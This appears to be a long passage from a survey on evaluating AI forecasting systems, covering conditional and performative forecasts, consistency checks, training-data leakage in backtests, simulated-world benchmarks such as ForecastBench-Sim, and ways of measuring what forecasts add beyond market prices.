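Othman and Sandholm showed that if the user always takes the action with the best forecast, no score can strictly reward honesty about the actions not taken. One remedy is for the user to take every action with a nonzero probability. According to Boeken and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 to divide each score by the user's probability of taking that action.

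Suppose the company follows the better forecast 90% of the time and uses the other supplier 10% of the time. After the division, the expected score is the sum of the expected Brier scores for the two suppliers, whichever one the forecasts favor. Honest forecasts score 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, which is better than the misleading forecasts' 0.63. Without the division, the misleading forecasts would still score better, with 0.135 against 0.225.

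The random choices reduce the company's chance of getting its order on time from 60% to 55%. If it used the other supplier only 1% of the time, the chance would be 59.5%, but the company would then multiply some scores by 100 and need about ten times as many decisions to measure an honest forecaster's score equally precisely. Randomizing only when the two forecasts are close would also reduce this loss, but a forecaster could avoid the randomization by exaggerating the gap. Few people would accept an aid agency deciding at random whether to evacuate its staff.

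#### Scoring the user's results

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) studied a score equal to the benefit the user gets. In the example, the forecaster would score 1 if the order arrived on time and 0 otherwise. It would average 0.6 by steering the company to Alder and 0.1 by steering it to Birch, so it has an incentive to help the company make the right choice.

But the forecaster needs only to put the better supplier first. Forecasts of 99% for Alder and 98% for Birch would earn just as much as honest ones. Boeken and colleagues fix part of this by adding a small reward for accuracy, which must be too small to make a worse action attractive. If the company knows that the suppliers' chances differ by more than 0.2, it can use

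score = benefit + 0.2 × (1 − Brier score)

Honest forecasts now earn 0.75 on average. Exaggerating Alder's chance to 99% earns 0.72, and steering the company to Birch earns 0.28.

The forecast for Birch still goes untested, and if the two options are nearly equal, the reward for accuracy has to be tiny. The user must also be able to measure the benefit, which is easy for a delivery but harder for the aid agency, which would have to weigh its staff's safety against its patients' treatment.

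#### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues also show how to subtract the unavoidable part of the Brier score, p(1 − p), after many similar decisions. If the company uses a supplier n times and a share s of the orders arrive on time, it grades a forecast f by

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (f − p)², so a forecaster who is right about the chosen supplier has an expected score of zero, whether that supplier is Alder or Birch. The forecaster no longer gains by steering the company to Birch, but doesn't lose by it either. The method also requires at least two outcomes for each action the user takes, so it cannot be used to grade advice on a one-off decision.

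Boeken and colleagues also mention Hudson's (2025) solution, in which several forecasters compete and one's gain is another's loss. Making the outcome easier to predict then helps a forecaster's rivals as well. An evaluator can also avoid the problem by grading an advisor on choices that other people made without seeing its forecasts. This is probably the most practical test for an AI advisor, although it does not show whether the advisor answers differently when someone will act on its answer.

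### Conditions that share a cause with the outcome

A correct conditional forecast can mislead a user about the effect of an action. Alexander imagines someone asking in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes simply because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027.

Suppose an opposition party's chance of winning an election depends on the economy beforehand, as does the chance of a recession the following year:

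| Economy before the vote | Chance of this economy | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Strong | 60% | 40% | 10% |

Suppose also that the winner has no effect on the economy. If the opposition wins, there is a 57% chance that the economy was already weak, so the chance of a recession is 33%. If the government wins, the chance of a recession is 17%. Both forecasts are correct, and both would score well over enough elections. But a voter who blamed the opposition for the difference would be mistaken, because the chance of a recession is 26% whoever the voters choose.

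Past decisions can mislead in the same way. The riverside road floods more often on nights when the engineer closes it, because the engineer closes it when a flood seems likely.

The solution is to add the shared cause to the condition. The advisor forecasts the chance of a recession for each combination of winner and economy, and the user averages these forecasts, weighted by the chances of a weak and a strong economy before the vote. For either winner, the result is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%.

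Ten yes-or-no causes give 1,024 combinations for each action. Alexander points out that asking people for so many forecasts would be crazy, but that an AI system could produce them for somewhat more money. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

Choosing the list and grading the forecasts are bigger difficulties than the number of forecasts. The list must include every important shared cause, and nobody can confirm that it does from outcome data alone. It should also leave out the consequences of the action. If an opposition win caused recessions by frightening investors, holding investors' confidence fixed would hide the harm. Most of the 1,024 combinations will never occur, so nobody can grade the forecasts for them.

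AI systems already publish conditional forecasts that readers could mistake for estimates of an effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading AI models. In September 2026 the models' median forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2030. Each model also forecast a measure of AI capabilities six months ahead. On the condition that this measure reached the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, the forecast risk was 1.42 times as high, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

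That factor doesn't show how much a policy of slowing AI progress would reduce the risk. For example, intense competition between companies might both speed up progress and make a catastrophe more likely. A policy that slowed progress but left the competition in place might then reduce the risk by less than the factor suggests.

### Warnings that prevent the event

If a government acts on a warning and prevents an epidemic, the warning looks like a false alarm. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast correct if it equals the event's probability after people have responded to the forecast, but sometimes no such forecast exists.

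Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance of overwhelming a city's hospitals without social distancing and a 10% chance with it. Officials will impose distancing if the forecast is above 60%. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because any forecast above 60% leads officials to lower the true chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%. A forecast could be correct only if the threshold were below 10% or at least 80%.

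The Brier score here gives the forecaster an incentive to understate the risk. A warning of 80% would lead officials to act and would have an expected score of 0.58 (lower is better). A forecast of exactly 60% would have an expected score of 0.20, the best available, because officials would do nothing and the hospitals would probably be overwhelmed.

Boeken and colleagues recommend making a separate forecast for each response. In the example, these are 80% without distancing and 10% with it. Both remain correct whatever the officials decide, as long as the forecasts affect the outbreak only through that decision. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several scenarios of future emissions.

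That proviso is hard to meet. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home, it changes the outcome even without official distancing, so the condition has to cover the public's behavior too. Boeken and colleagues prove that when an evaluator knows only which factors influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition covers every route by which the forecast can affect the outcome. Even then, the forecaster may have a reason to misreport, as with the two suppliers.

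Some Covid-19 forecasters instead looked only a short time ahead, before new measures would have much effect. This kept their forecasts gradable but left users less time to prepare.

The simplest solution, where possible, is to ask about an event that the user's action cannot change. The engineer's question is whether water will cover the road, which anyone can check even on a night when the road is closed. If the question were whether cars would be damaged, every successful warning would look like a false alarm, because closing the road would have prevented the damage.

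When no such event exists, the evaluator should record whether the user acted and grade only the forecast for that choice. But if officials act on every warning, the evaluator can't test the advisor's forecasts of what would happen without action, and won't notice if the advisor constantly exaggerates the danger. To catch this, the evaluator needs some similar places or periods in which nobody acted.

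### How well AI forecasters handle conditions

There is little real-world evidence on how well AI systems forecast conditional questions. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Alexander gives no figures and doesn't describe the test, so the size of the gap is unclear. AI forecasters have also improved greatly since the test.

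Experts who spoke to Alexander expected AI systems' ability to answer conditional questions to improve gradually rather than appear suddenly. They thought the systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark experiment that should measure this better within a few months.

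The newest results come from simulated worlds. Lee and colleagues found that AI models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction after learning a new fact, but by the wrong amount. None beat a baseline that ignored the fact, although all beat the equivalent baseline when forecasting the effects of vaccination. Until there are comparable results from real questions, a good rank on ForecastBench or FutureEval is weak evidence that an advisor's "what if" answers are equally good.

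### Consistency checks

An evaluator can look for some errors before any question resolves, because the probabilities of related events must fit together. For example, the overall chance of bankruptcy must equal the average of the chances in the two branches, weighted by how likely each branch is:

P(bankrupt) = P(missed) × P(bankrupt if missed) + P(on time) × P(bankrupt if on time)

With the manufacturer's figures, the weighted average is 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 4% = 10%. If an advisor forecasts 10% overall but 40% and 6% for the two branches, the same weights give 12.8%, so at least one of its forecasts must be wrong.

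In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Hickman and Agrawal (2025) describe a similar case, in which an expert first says 10% and then arrives at 13% by thinking through the two branches. They treat the change as useful information because it suggests that considering the condition clarified the expert's view. That makes sense when interviewing a person, but such a change is less reassuring in a finished AI advisor, whose users may see only one of the two answers.

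The size of an inconsistency can be expressed as the profit that a trader could make by betting at the advisor's probabilities. Suppose the advisor gives a 20% chance of a missed payment and a 34% chance of bankruptcy if that happens, but a 12% chance that both will happen. The first two forecasts imply 6.8%. A trader could then make three bets:

| Bet | Both happen | Missed payment only | Payment on time |
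|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a $1 bet on both events for $0.12 | −$0.88 | +$0.12 | +$0.12 |
| Buy a $1 bet on bankruptcy for $0.34, refunded if the supplier pays on time | +$0.66 | −$0.34 | $0 |
| Buy a $0.34 bet on a missed payment for $0.068 | +$0.272 | +$0.272 | −$0.068 |
| Total | +$0.052 | +$0.052 | +$0.052 |

The trader gains 5.2 cents, the gap between 12% and 6.8%, whatever happens. An evaluator can run thousands of such checks in a day, including on questions about 2050.

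More consistent language-model forecasters have tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, but other logical checks were much less informative. These correlations may arise partly because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate, so they don't show that making a particular system more consistent would make it more accurate.

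The checks also need care with interventional forecasts, which do not have to average out in the same way. Suppose a road floods on 1% of nights, and cars will be stranded if it is open. The engineer closes it on 3% of nights, including four fifths of the nights when it floods, so cars are stranded on 0.2% of nights. An advisor could correctly say that the chance would be 1% if the road were always open and zero if it were always closed. Weighting those answers by how often the engineer leaves the road open or closes it gives 0.97%, not 0.2%, even though all the forecasts are correct.

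A system can also pass a consistency check by design. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, its system forecasts both branches together so that they stay coherent. This helps users, but it makes consistency weaker evidence of understanding. An evaluator can make the test harder by asking for each branch in a separate session, without showing the system its other answers.

A forecaster can be consistent and still be useless. One that gives the supplier a 10% chance of bankruptcy whether or not the supplier misses a payment will pass every check above, provided its joint forecasts match. The forecaster whose forecasts led the company to choose Birch will also pass.

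## Testing on rare events with replayed simulations

An evaluator needs outcomes to check whether the events a forecaster rates at 2% happen 2% of the time, because consistency checks cannot show this. Collecting enough rare events takes many questions. If 2% of questions resolve yes, an evaluator needs about 2,500 questions to collect 50 events.

With only 500 questions, about ten events would happen. If the true rate were 3%, the evaluator would expect 15 events but would still see ten or fewer about 12% of the time, so ten events are weak evidence against a forecaster who says 3%. With 2,500 questions, a true rate of 3% would produce 50 or fewer events less than 1% of the time. Even if every question in FutureEval's spring round had concerned events this rare, it would take more than eight such rounds to reach 50 events.

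A few wrong resolutions can badly distort the result. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, an expert rechecked 100 answers found by AI agents and disagreed with four: one false yes, one missed event, and two questions that should have been void. Suppose the agents wrongly record 1% of non-events as events. Among 2,500 questions with 50 real events, they would add about 25 false ones, so a third of the recorded events would be false. A forecaster who always said 3% would look perfectly calibrated, while one who correctly said 2% would seem to understate the risk. Forecaster B, who flagged three quarters of the turning points in the earlier example, would appear to have flagged about half.

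One false yes in 100 gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. Rechecking the 75 recorded events would address this. At the expert's average of 13 minutes per question, it would take about 16 hours, compared with 540 hours for all 2,500 questions. Missed events matter less here, because even if the agents missed 3% of events, that would be one or two out of 50.

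### Pooling similar events

An evaluator can collect more events by pooling similar ones, such as floods on many rivers or coups in many countries. But pooled events often share causes. The historical measles dataset described below has 1,339 outbreaks, each covering one US state in one season, but they come from only 35 seasons. If outcomes in the same season had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,339 outbreaks would carry about as much information as 160 independent ones.

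Pooling also lets a system score well by identifying dangerous places, even if it can't predict when trouble will start. Poor prediction of timing was the main weakness of the conflict models in the ViEWS competition. An evaluator can check for this weakness by comparing a system's forecasts for the same place at different times.

### Past events with frozen evidence

Past events provide thousands of resolved questions at once, including rare ones, as long as the forecaster sees only what people knew at the time. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) let language models search only an archive of Reddit posts from before a chosen date. They graded the forecasts against both the outcome and the Polymarket price on that date. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, by up to 23%. It improved forecasts about sports and awards but worsened those about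 entertainment, where the posts contained more hype than evidence.

A search engine's date filter is a poor substitute for a frozen archive because it can let through later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked Google's filter on 393 Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One search about North Korean missile tests returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with such leaks, a language model had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most.

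Frozen pages do not remove what a model learned in training. Telling it to ignore later knowledge doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why this is especially damaging for tests on turning points. They treat a contaminated forecast as a blend:

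forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

If a forecast puts weight w on the leaked outcome and 1 − w on the forecast the model would have made without the leak, its error is (1 − w) times the error without the leak. Its Brier score is therefore (1 − w)² times the score without the leak, so w = 0.5 cuts the score by 75%.

Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome would give an event a 5% chance. If the event happened, a system that partly remembers it might move its forecast halfway toward the outcome, to 52.5%, which would improve its Brier score from 0.90 to 0.23. If the event did not happen, the same halfway shift would improve the score by only 0.002. Across many such questions, 95% of the false improvement would come from the 5% of events that happened. A contaminated test would therefore make a system look good at forecasting rare events, which is the skill the evaluator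 most wants to measure.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still failed. Models legitimately have more information about the months close to their cutoff, and the check can't distinguish this from leakage. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose training ended before the events.

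Hindsight can also affect the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down. The news covers it less afterwards, so someone who writes questions from later articles will ask about it less than someone writing at the time would have. They suggest keeping only questions for which the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test.

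### How ForecastBench-Sim works

A simulated world has no history for a model to remember, and an evaluator can run it as often as needed. In 2017 the US intelligence research agency IARPA proposed scoring "what if" forecasts this way, using reports of computer-played Civilization games. Lee and colleagues published a first version of ForecastBench-Sim in June 2026, built on one strategy game, in which each question resolved on a single hidden continuation. The November version by Lee and colleagues replays each world many times and uses three simulators:

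| | Micropolis | FreeCiv | Starsim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it simulates | A city, using the open-source release of SimCity | Five computer-played civilizations | An epidemic among 5,000 people |
| Worlds | 15 cities, each paused in years 20 and 30 | 8 games, paused at turn 60 | 4 outbreaks, paused on day 20 |
| Forecasts look ahead | 3 to 10 game years | 30 to 150 turns | 20 or 40 days |
| Main purpose | Rare events | Updating on a new fact | Effects of vaccination |

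The program pauses a world and writes a text report on the world's current state and history. Models read the report and answer questions about what will happen next. The program then restarts the world 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. If a nuclear plant melts down in 15 of the 1,000 replays, the probability of a meltdown, q, is about 1.5%. For one Micropolis city, this takes less than two minutes on one processor core.

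For a probability near 1.5%, an estimate from 1,000 replays is usually within 0.8 percentage points of the true value. That many replays can't measure much rarer risks, since an event that never occurs in 1,000 replays could still have a probability of 0.3%. The benchmark leaves questions about such events out of its rare-event set.

A rare-event question is one with q above zero and no higher than 5%. Choosing questions by q rather than by whether the event happened avoids the forecaster's dilemma, so forecasters who exaggerate risks gain no advantage.

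The replays also remove most of the luck from scoring. Lee and colleagues take the expected loss of a forecast f and subtract the expected loss of q itself, which leaves an excess score:

excess Brier score = (f − q)²
excess bits = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

Excess bits come from the log score, and Lee and colleagues use them for rare events. For an event with a true probability of 1.5%, the scores are:

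| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.039 |
| 5% | 0.0012 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.0812 | 0.421 |

When the actual risk is 1.5%, a forecast of 0.1% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 5%, although it understates the risk by a factor of fifteen. But the 5% forecast gets the better log score. For quantities, models give five percentiles, which are scored with an approximate continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The excess score is that score minus the score of the replays' own percentiles.

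### Rare events in a city

Lee and colleagues asked 24 language models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the Micropolis cities, including whether a monster would appear or a train would crash. Of these, 940 were about rare events, with an average probability of 1.5%. Every model overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%, though more capable models overestimated them less. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an excess of 0.048 bits, and the worst, Qwen3.5-Flash, had 0.599. A base rate from the other cities scored 0.124, and 16 of the 24 models beat it.

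A user with a 5% threshold should not act on any of these 940 questions, but one who followed a model that typically forecast 10% would take many unnecessary precautions.

Part of the overestimate may come from how the benchmark selects questions. Suppose the reports on two cities look identical but omit a detail that makes the chance of a meltdown 2% in one city and 38% in the other. The best forecast from the reports is 20% for both. Only the first city's question enters the rare-event set, where 20% looks ten times too high, while the second city's question, for which 20% looks too low, goes into the mid-range set.

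Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the size of the overestimate also depended on the prompt. In a smaller test with eight models and five cities, forecasts for rare events averaged 15 percentage points too high when each prompt contained one question, but 7 points too high when it contained 50. With one question per prompt, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65, the first example in the answer-format instructions, almost a quarter of the time. Evaluators should therefore test an advisor with the prompts its users will send.

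### Facts and forecasts in a strategy game

FreeCiv was much harder. On 750 questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, the true probabilities averaged 50% and the models' forecasts averaged 31%. The forecasts hardly rose with the true probability (correlation 0.19), and no model beat a base rate taken from the other games. On 50 questions about nearly certain events, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

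On FreeCiv's rare events, forecasts averaged between 13% and 34% when the true average was 2%. The base rate from the other games averaged 17% on the same questions, so much of this overestimate probably comes from selection and the difficulty of telling the games apart.

The nine models that beat the base rate on rare events were those that gave the lowest forecasts overall, which hurt their scores on other questions. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on rare events and 22nd on the mid-range questions, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked 18th on rare events and first on the mid-range questions. A benchmark with only rare events would have rewarded Claude Sonnet 5 for its general tendency to give low forecasts.

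To test how models update their forecasts on new information, Lee and colleagues told them one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost at least three cities, and asked the question again. They calculated the correct new probability from the replays in which the fact was true. In 185 of the 400 pairs of a question and a fact, the fact changed the correct probability by more than five percentage points. In those pairs, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time.

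The size of the change was less reliable. Forecasts moved by about 18 points on average, while the true probability moved by about 7. When the researchers asked again without revealing a new fact, forecasts moved by less than 3 points, so the models were responding to the facts. But on average the updates did not improve the score. They did the most harm when the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, such as when a model learned that a civilization had lost cities and then forecast its number of cities.

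Most of the final error came from the models' initial forecasts. The average excess Brier score after the update was 0.119. Someone who knew the correct initial probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. A user could reasonably trust the direction of an advisor's update more than the new probability, at least until the advisor has shown that it gets the size of its updates right.

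### Vaccination in an epidemic

In Starsim, models read how many people had caught a disease by day 20 and forecast how many more would catch it. They then did so again with a vaccination campaign on day 21. The vaccine cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. In one of the four outbreaks, the replays gave these results:

| Share of people vaccinated | Median new infections by day 40 |
|---|---|
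| None | 1,669 |
| 25% | 863 |
| 50% | 388 |
| 90% | 55 |

All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccination, but that baseline is easy to beat because vaccination changes the outcome so much. The scores also combine skill at forecasting the epidemic with skill at forecasting the vaccine's effect, so they do not measure how well the models estimated the effect alone.

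For the epidemic without vaccination, Lee and colleagues used a tougher baseline, a standard disease model with two equations:

new infections per day = 6p × S × I / N
recoveries per day = I / 10

Each person meets about six others a day. In the outbreak above, the chance of infection per contact (p) was 3%, and in a population (N) of 5,000, 4,569 people had not yet caught the disease (S) and 327 were infectious (I). These values give 54 new infections and 33 recoveries on the first day, so the number of infectious people grows. A constant 54 new infections a day would give about 1,080 by day 40, far below the actual median of 1,669.

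Only seven of the 24 models beat these equations, although the equations give a single number with no range of uncertainty. The report contained every number the equations need, so missing information does not explain the other models' poor results. An advisor that can run code could solve the equations in seconds, and an evaluator should check whether it does.

### Forecasts of growth that were too low

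If a forecaster's 75th percentiles are right, outcomes should exceed them at most 25% of the time. In FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time. Most of the quantities, such as territory and technologies, grew strongly after the game was paused. For the number of wonders built, however, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile only 8.2% of the time.

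Lee and colleagues then looked for the same error in real data, using weekly measles reports from US states for seasons starting between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, averaged over 28 models. A calibrated forecast would be exceeded 25% of the time, and every model's rate was higher than that. Most prompts did not say what the numbers measured, but on a smaller set of outbreaks, telling the models that the data were measles cases did not help.

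The 82.3% figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers chose outbreaks that grew large enough and set the forecast dates before their peaks, which required looking at the whole season. A forecaster who correctly expected many small outbreaks to fade would have looked too cautious on this sample. The researchers also found the error while exploring the data, after a different hypothesis had failed. The similar result in FreeCiv, where they did not select for large outcomes in this way, makes the error more believable.

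The models also overestimated some quantities. In the June version, their forecasts of civilizations' treasuries were much too high at the longest horizons, where about half of the treasuries ended up below a model's 10th percentile.

When a question named an unlikely event, the models usually gave it too high a probability, but when a quantity was growing steadily, they usually left too little room for further growth. These results do not fit the claim that AI systems underrate change. Raising every forecast of change would help a hospital planning beds for an epidemic, but it would give a town with a long list of possible disasters even more false alarms. An evaluator should test the two kinds of question separately and correct the forecasts for each kind based on its own past results.

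Some turning points combine both kinds. AI's solution of a Millennium Problem was a single named event that also depended on rapid growth in what AI could do. The simulations do not show which error would be larger in such a case.

### How far the results apply

The replays start from the complete state of a world, but the models are given only a report, so even a forecast that made the best possible use of the report might have an excess score above zero. Giving models the complete state, or varying how much of it they are given, would show how much of the error comes from this missing information.

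Lee and colleagues also requested the lowest reasoning setting that each model supported. They raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 of FreeCiv's mid-range questions. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. One extra level is a limited test, and the models also worked without the research steps and combined forecasts that the leading systems on ForecastBench use. The results therefore describe language models answering a prompt quickly and may understate how well a complete advisor would perform.

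The games are familiar, which could help or mislead a model. The researchers tested the models on 206 statements about how Micropolis works, including 20 about features that exist only in later SimCity games. On average, the models marked 16% of those 20 as true, while GPT-5 Mini marked 60%. Models that knew the rules better also made better forecasts on the city's mid-range questions, even after adjusting for general capability, but there was no clear link for rare events. An evaluator could make the test harder by changing some of the rules without telling the models.

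It is not yet clear whether skill at forecasting these simulated worlds carries over to the real one. The models' overall ranking correlated strongly with their ranking on FutureEval (0.90 over 18 models) but much less with their ranking on ForecastBench (0.37 over 17). More capable models tend to do well on all of these tests. After adjusting for that, the remaining correlations were too uncertain to show that the simulations measure a forecasting skill separate from general capability. FreeCiv's civilizations also follow fixed rules, whereas real governments and armies adapt to their opponents.

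An evaluator with a good simulator of the user's problem can narrow this gap. For example, the flood engineer's advisor could forecast replays of a river model instead of a game. But the advisor would learn nothing about the river model's mistakes. If the model makes extreme floods too rare, an advisor that matches it perfectly will have an excess score of zero but still understate the danger.

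## Measuring what an AI forecaster adds to what is already known

The engineer who closes the riverside road can consult the river's flood record and the public weather forecast for free. An advisor has decision value for the engineer only if it leads to better decisions than those sources would. Likewise, someone who follows a prediction market already has the price, so an advisor that repeats it has no decision value for them, even if the price is accurate.

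### What copying a price earns

The market prices that ForecastBench shows entrants are ten days old when forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that submitting those prices unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the market index on 11 August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it, and Cassi scored 5.67 above. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the prices, barely better than always saying 50%. With the prices, they typically scored 68.1, which is still lower than if they had copied them.

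Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was demonstrably more accurate. Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price (p = 0.004 and 0.017), which is some evidence of skill because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer. A forecaster that copied the older price exactly would also score worse than the newer one, by about 0.0076 Brier points, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price in their prompts.

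### Why subtracting the price's score leaves the ranking unchanged

An obvious remedy is to score each forecaster by how much it beats the price. If all forecasters answer the same N questions, a forecaster's average edge is

edge = (1/N) Σ (price − outcome)² − (1/N) Σ (forecast − outcome)²
= price's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

The price's Brier score is the same for every forecaster, so ranking by edge gives the same order as ranking by Brier score. Dividing the edge by the price's score doesn't change the order either.

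*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint from Vaticinus Research, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Its authors build forecasting systems. In the July 2024 round, the price had a Brier score of 0.069, and all 130 combinations of model and prompt did worse. The best scored 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 had the price in their prompts. In a ranking by edge, the models that copied the price most successfully would have appeared to add the most information to it.

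The subtraction still shows which forecasters are above or below the price, and ForecastBench uses it to adjust for question difficulty. But it doesn't distinguish a forecaster that copies the price from one that has information of its own.

Suppose the market prices half of a set of questions at 70% and half at 30%, and these prices are calibrated. A researcher has a source that traders don't know about. At each price, the source is favorable half the time, and the true chance is then 10 percentage points above the price. Otherwise it is 10 points below. The researcher ignores the price and forecasts 60% when the source is favorable and 40% when it is unfavorable, which is also calibrated.

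A forecaster that copies the price has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and the researcher has 0.24, so the copier ranks first. But someone who combined the price with the researcher's forecast could give the correct probability of 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% and score 0.20. Of the two, only the researcher is useful to someone who already has the price.

The improvement helps only users whose decisions it changes. For example, a user who acts only when the chance is at least 65% would stop acting on the questions where the chance is really 60%.

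### The gain in fit

One way to detect such information is to fit two statistical models to the outcomes. The first predicts each outcome from the price alone, and the second adds the forecast:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds(price)
log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds(price) + c × log-odds(forecast)

The gain in fit is the improvement in average log score from the first model to the second. In the example it is zero for the copier and 0.024 nats for the researcher.

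The coefficient c is hard to interpret when a forecast closely follows the price, because the fitted model can't separate their contributions. The Vaticinus preprint ranked AI models by c on random halves of the questions, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. The gain in fit was even less reliable for ranking individual models (0.09), so the preprint uses it only for groups.

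The gain also needs a correction, because adding even a useless forecast improves the fit to the same data by about 1/(2N) on average, or 0.002 nats with 250 questions and 0.01 with 50. Testing the fitted models on questions they haven't seen avoids the problem if there are enough questions. The gain also doesn't measure calibration. If the researcher said 99% and 1% instead of 60% and 40%, the gain would still be 0.024 nats because the fitted model would correct the exaggeration, but a user who read those forecasts directly would be badly misled.

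The preprint applied the measure to 370,972 market forecasts made between July 2024 and May 2026. After the correction, frontier models added about 0.001 nats beyond the market price, and newer models added no more than older ones. In the one round with published human forecasts, 23 superforecasters added about 0.09 nats. On the 56 questions that the superforecasters answered, the gap was 0.087 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

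The result for the models is fairly solid, but it covers models that answered a prompt, sometimes with news articles supplied. Research systems entered by outside teams averaged 0.004 nats, though that advantage depended on a single round. The human figure is much less certain because each superforecaster answered only about 28 market questions, too few to test the fitted models on new ones. Some of the human gain may also come from correcting known biases in prices.

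### The gain from combining a forecast with the price

Another approach is to average the forecast with the price and check whether the average beats the price alone. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster* for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research each question separately, and a supervising agent searches for facts to settle their disagreements. The team chose the weights for the average that gave the best Brier score, then tested them on questions that weren't used to choose them.

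| Question set | AIA Forecaster | Market price | Weighted average | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
| 1,610 questions from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |

On the second set, the system's forecasts were less accurate than the market price but still improved it when the two were combined, as the researcher's would. The set's 1,610 questions cover only 322 markets at five dates each, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 separate markets would be. In a live test in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed, too few to show a real difference.

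*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining a language model's forecast with the market price improved predictions. It studied markets on which words executives would say on earnings calls.

A weighted average can understate what a forecaster adds. In the example, the best average gives the researcher 20% of the weight and scores 0.208, though a better combination would score 0.20. A weighted average can also overstate what a forecaster adds, because if prices are too extreme, averaging them with a constant forecast of 50% improves the score. An evaluator should therefore first correct the calibration of the prices using earlier data.

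Another option is to give the system the market price and let it combine the price with its other evidence. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes BLF, a system that keeps a written summary of the evidence and revises its probability after each search. Murphy tested it on 400 past ForecastBench questions, half of them market questions. Without the price, BLF's index score on the market questions was 77.1, below the price's own score of 81.5. With the price and a final calibration step, BLF scored 85.2, significantly better than the price. Four leading rivals, including Cassi, were statistically indistinguishable from the price.

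BLF's Brier score was about 0.012 better than the market price's. Some of that lead may come from fresher information. Murphy calls the crowd forecast the "freeze value", which is ForecastBench's name for the price from ten days before the due date. BLF could search for news up to the due date, and for some markets it could also look up recent prices. If the baseline was the older price, BLF had ten more days of information. In Dominus's larger sample, the price's own score improved by 0.0076 over those ten days. Leaked outcomes are probably a smaller problem, since an audit found later information in 1.5% of the search results BLF saw. A fair test would compare BLF's forecast with the market price at the same moment.

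### Trading returns

Profit seems a natural measure of added information, since a trader who only repeats the market price cannot expect to make any. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses profit as a measure in Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on the US exchange Kalshi. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a No contract pays $1 if it does not. The benchmark bets $1 on every market, buying whichever contract has the higher expected payout per dollar under the forecast.

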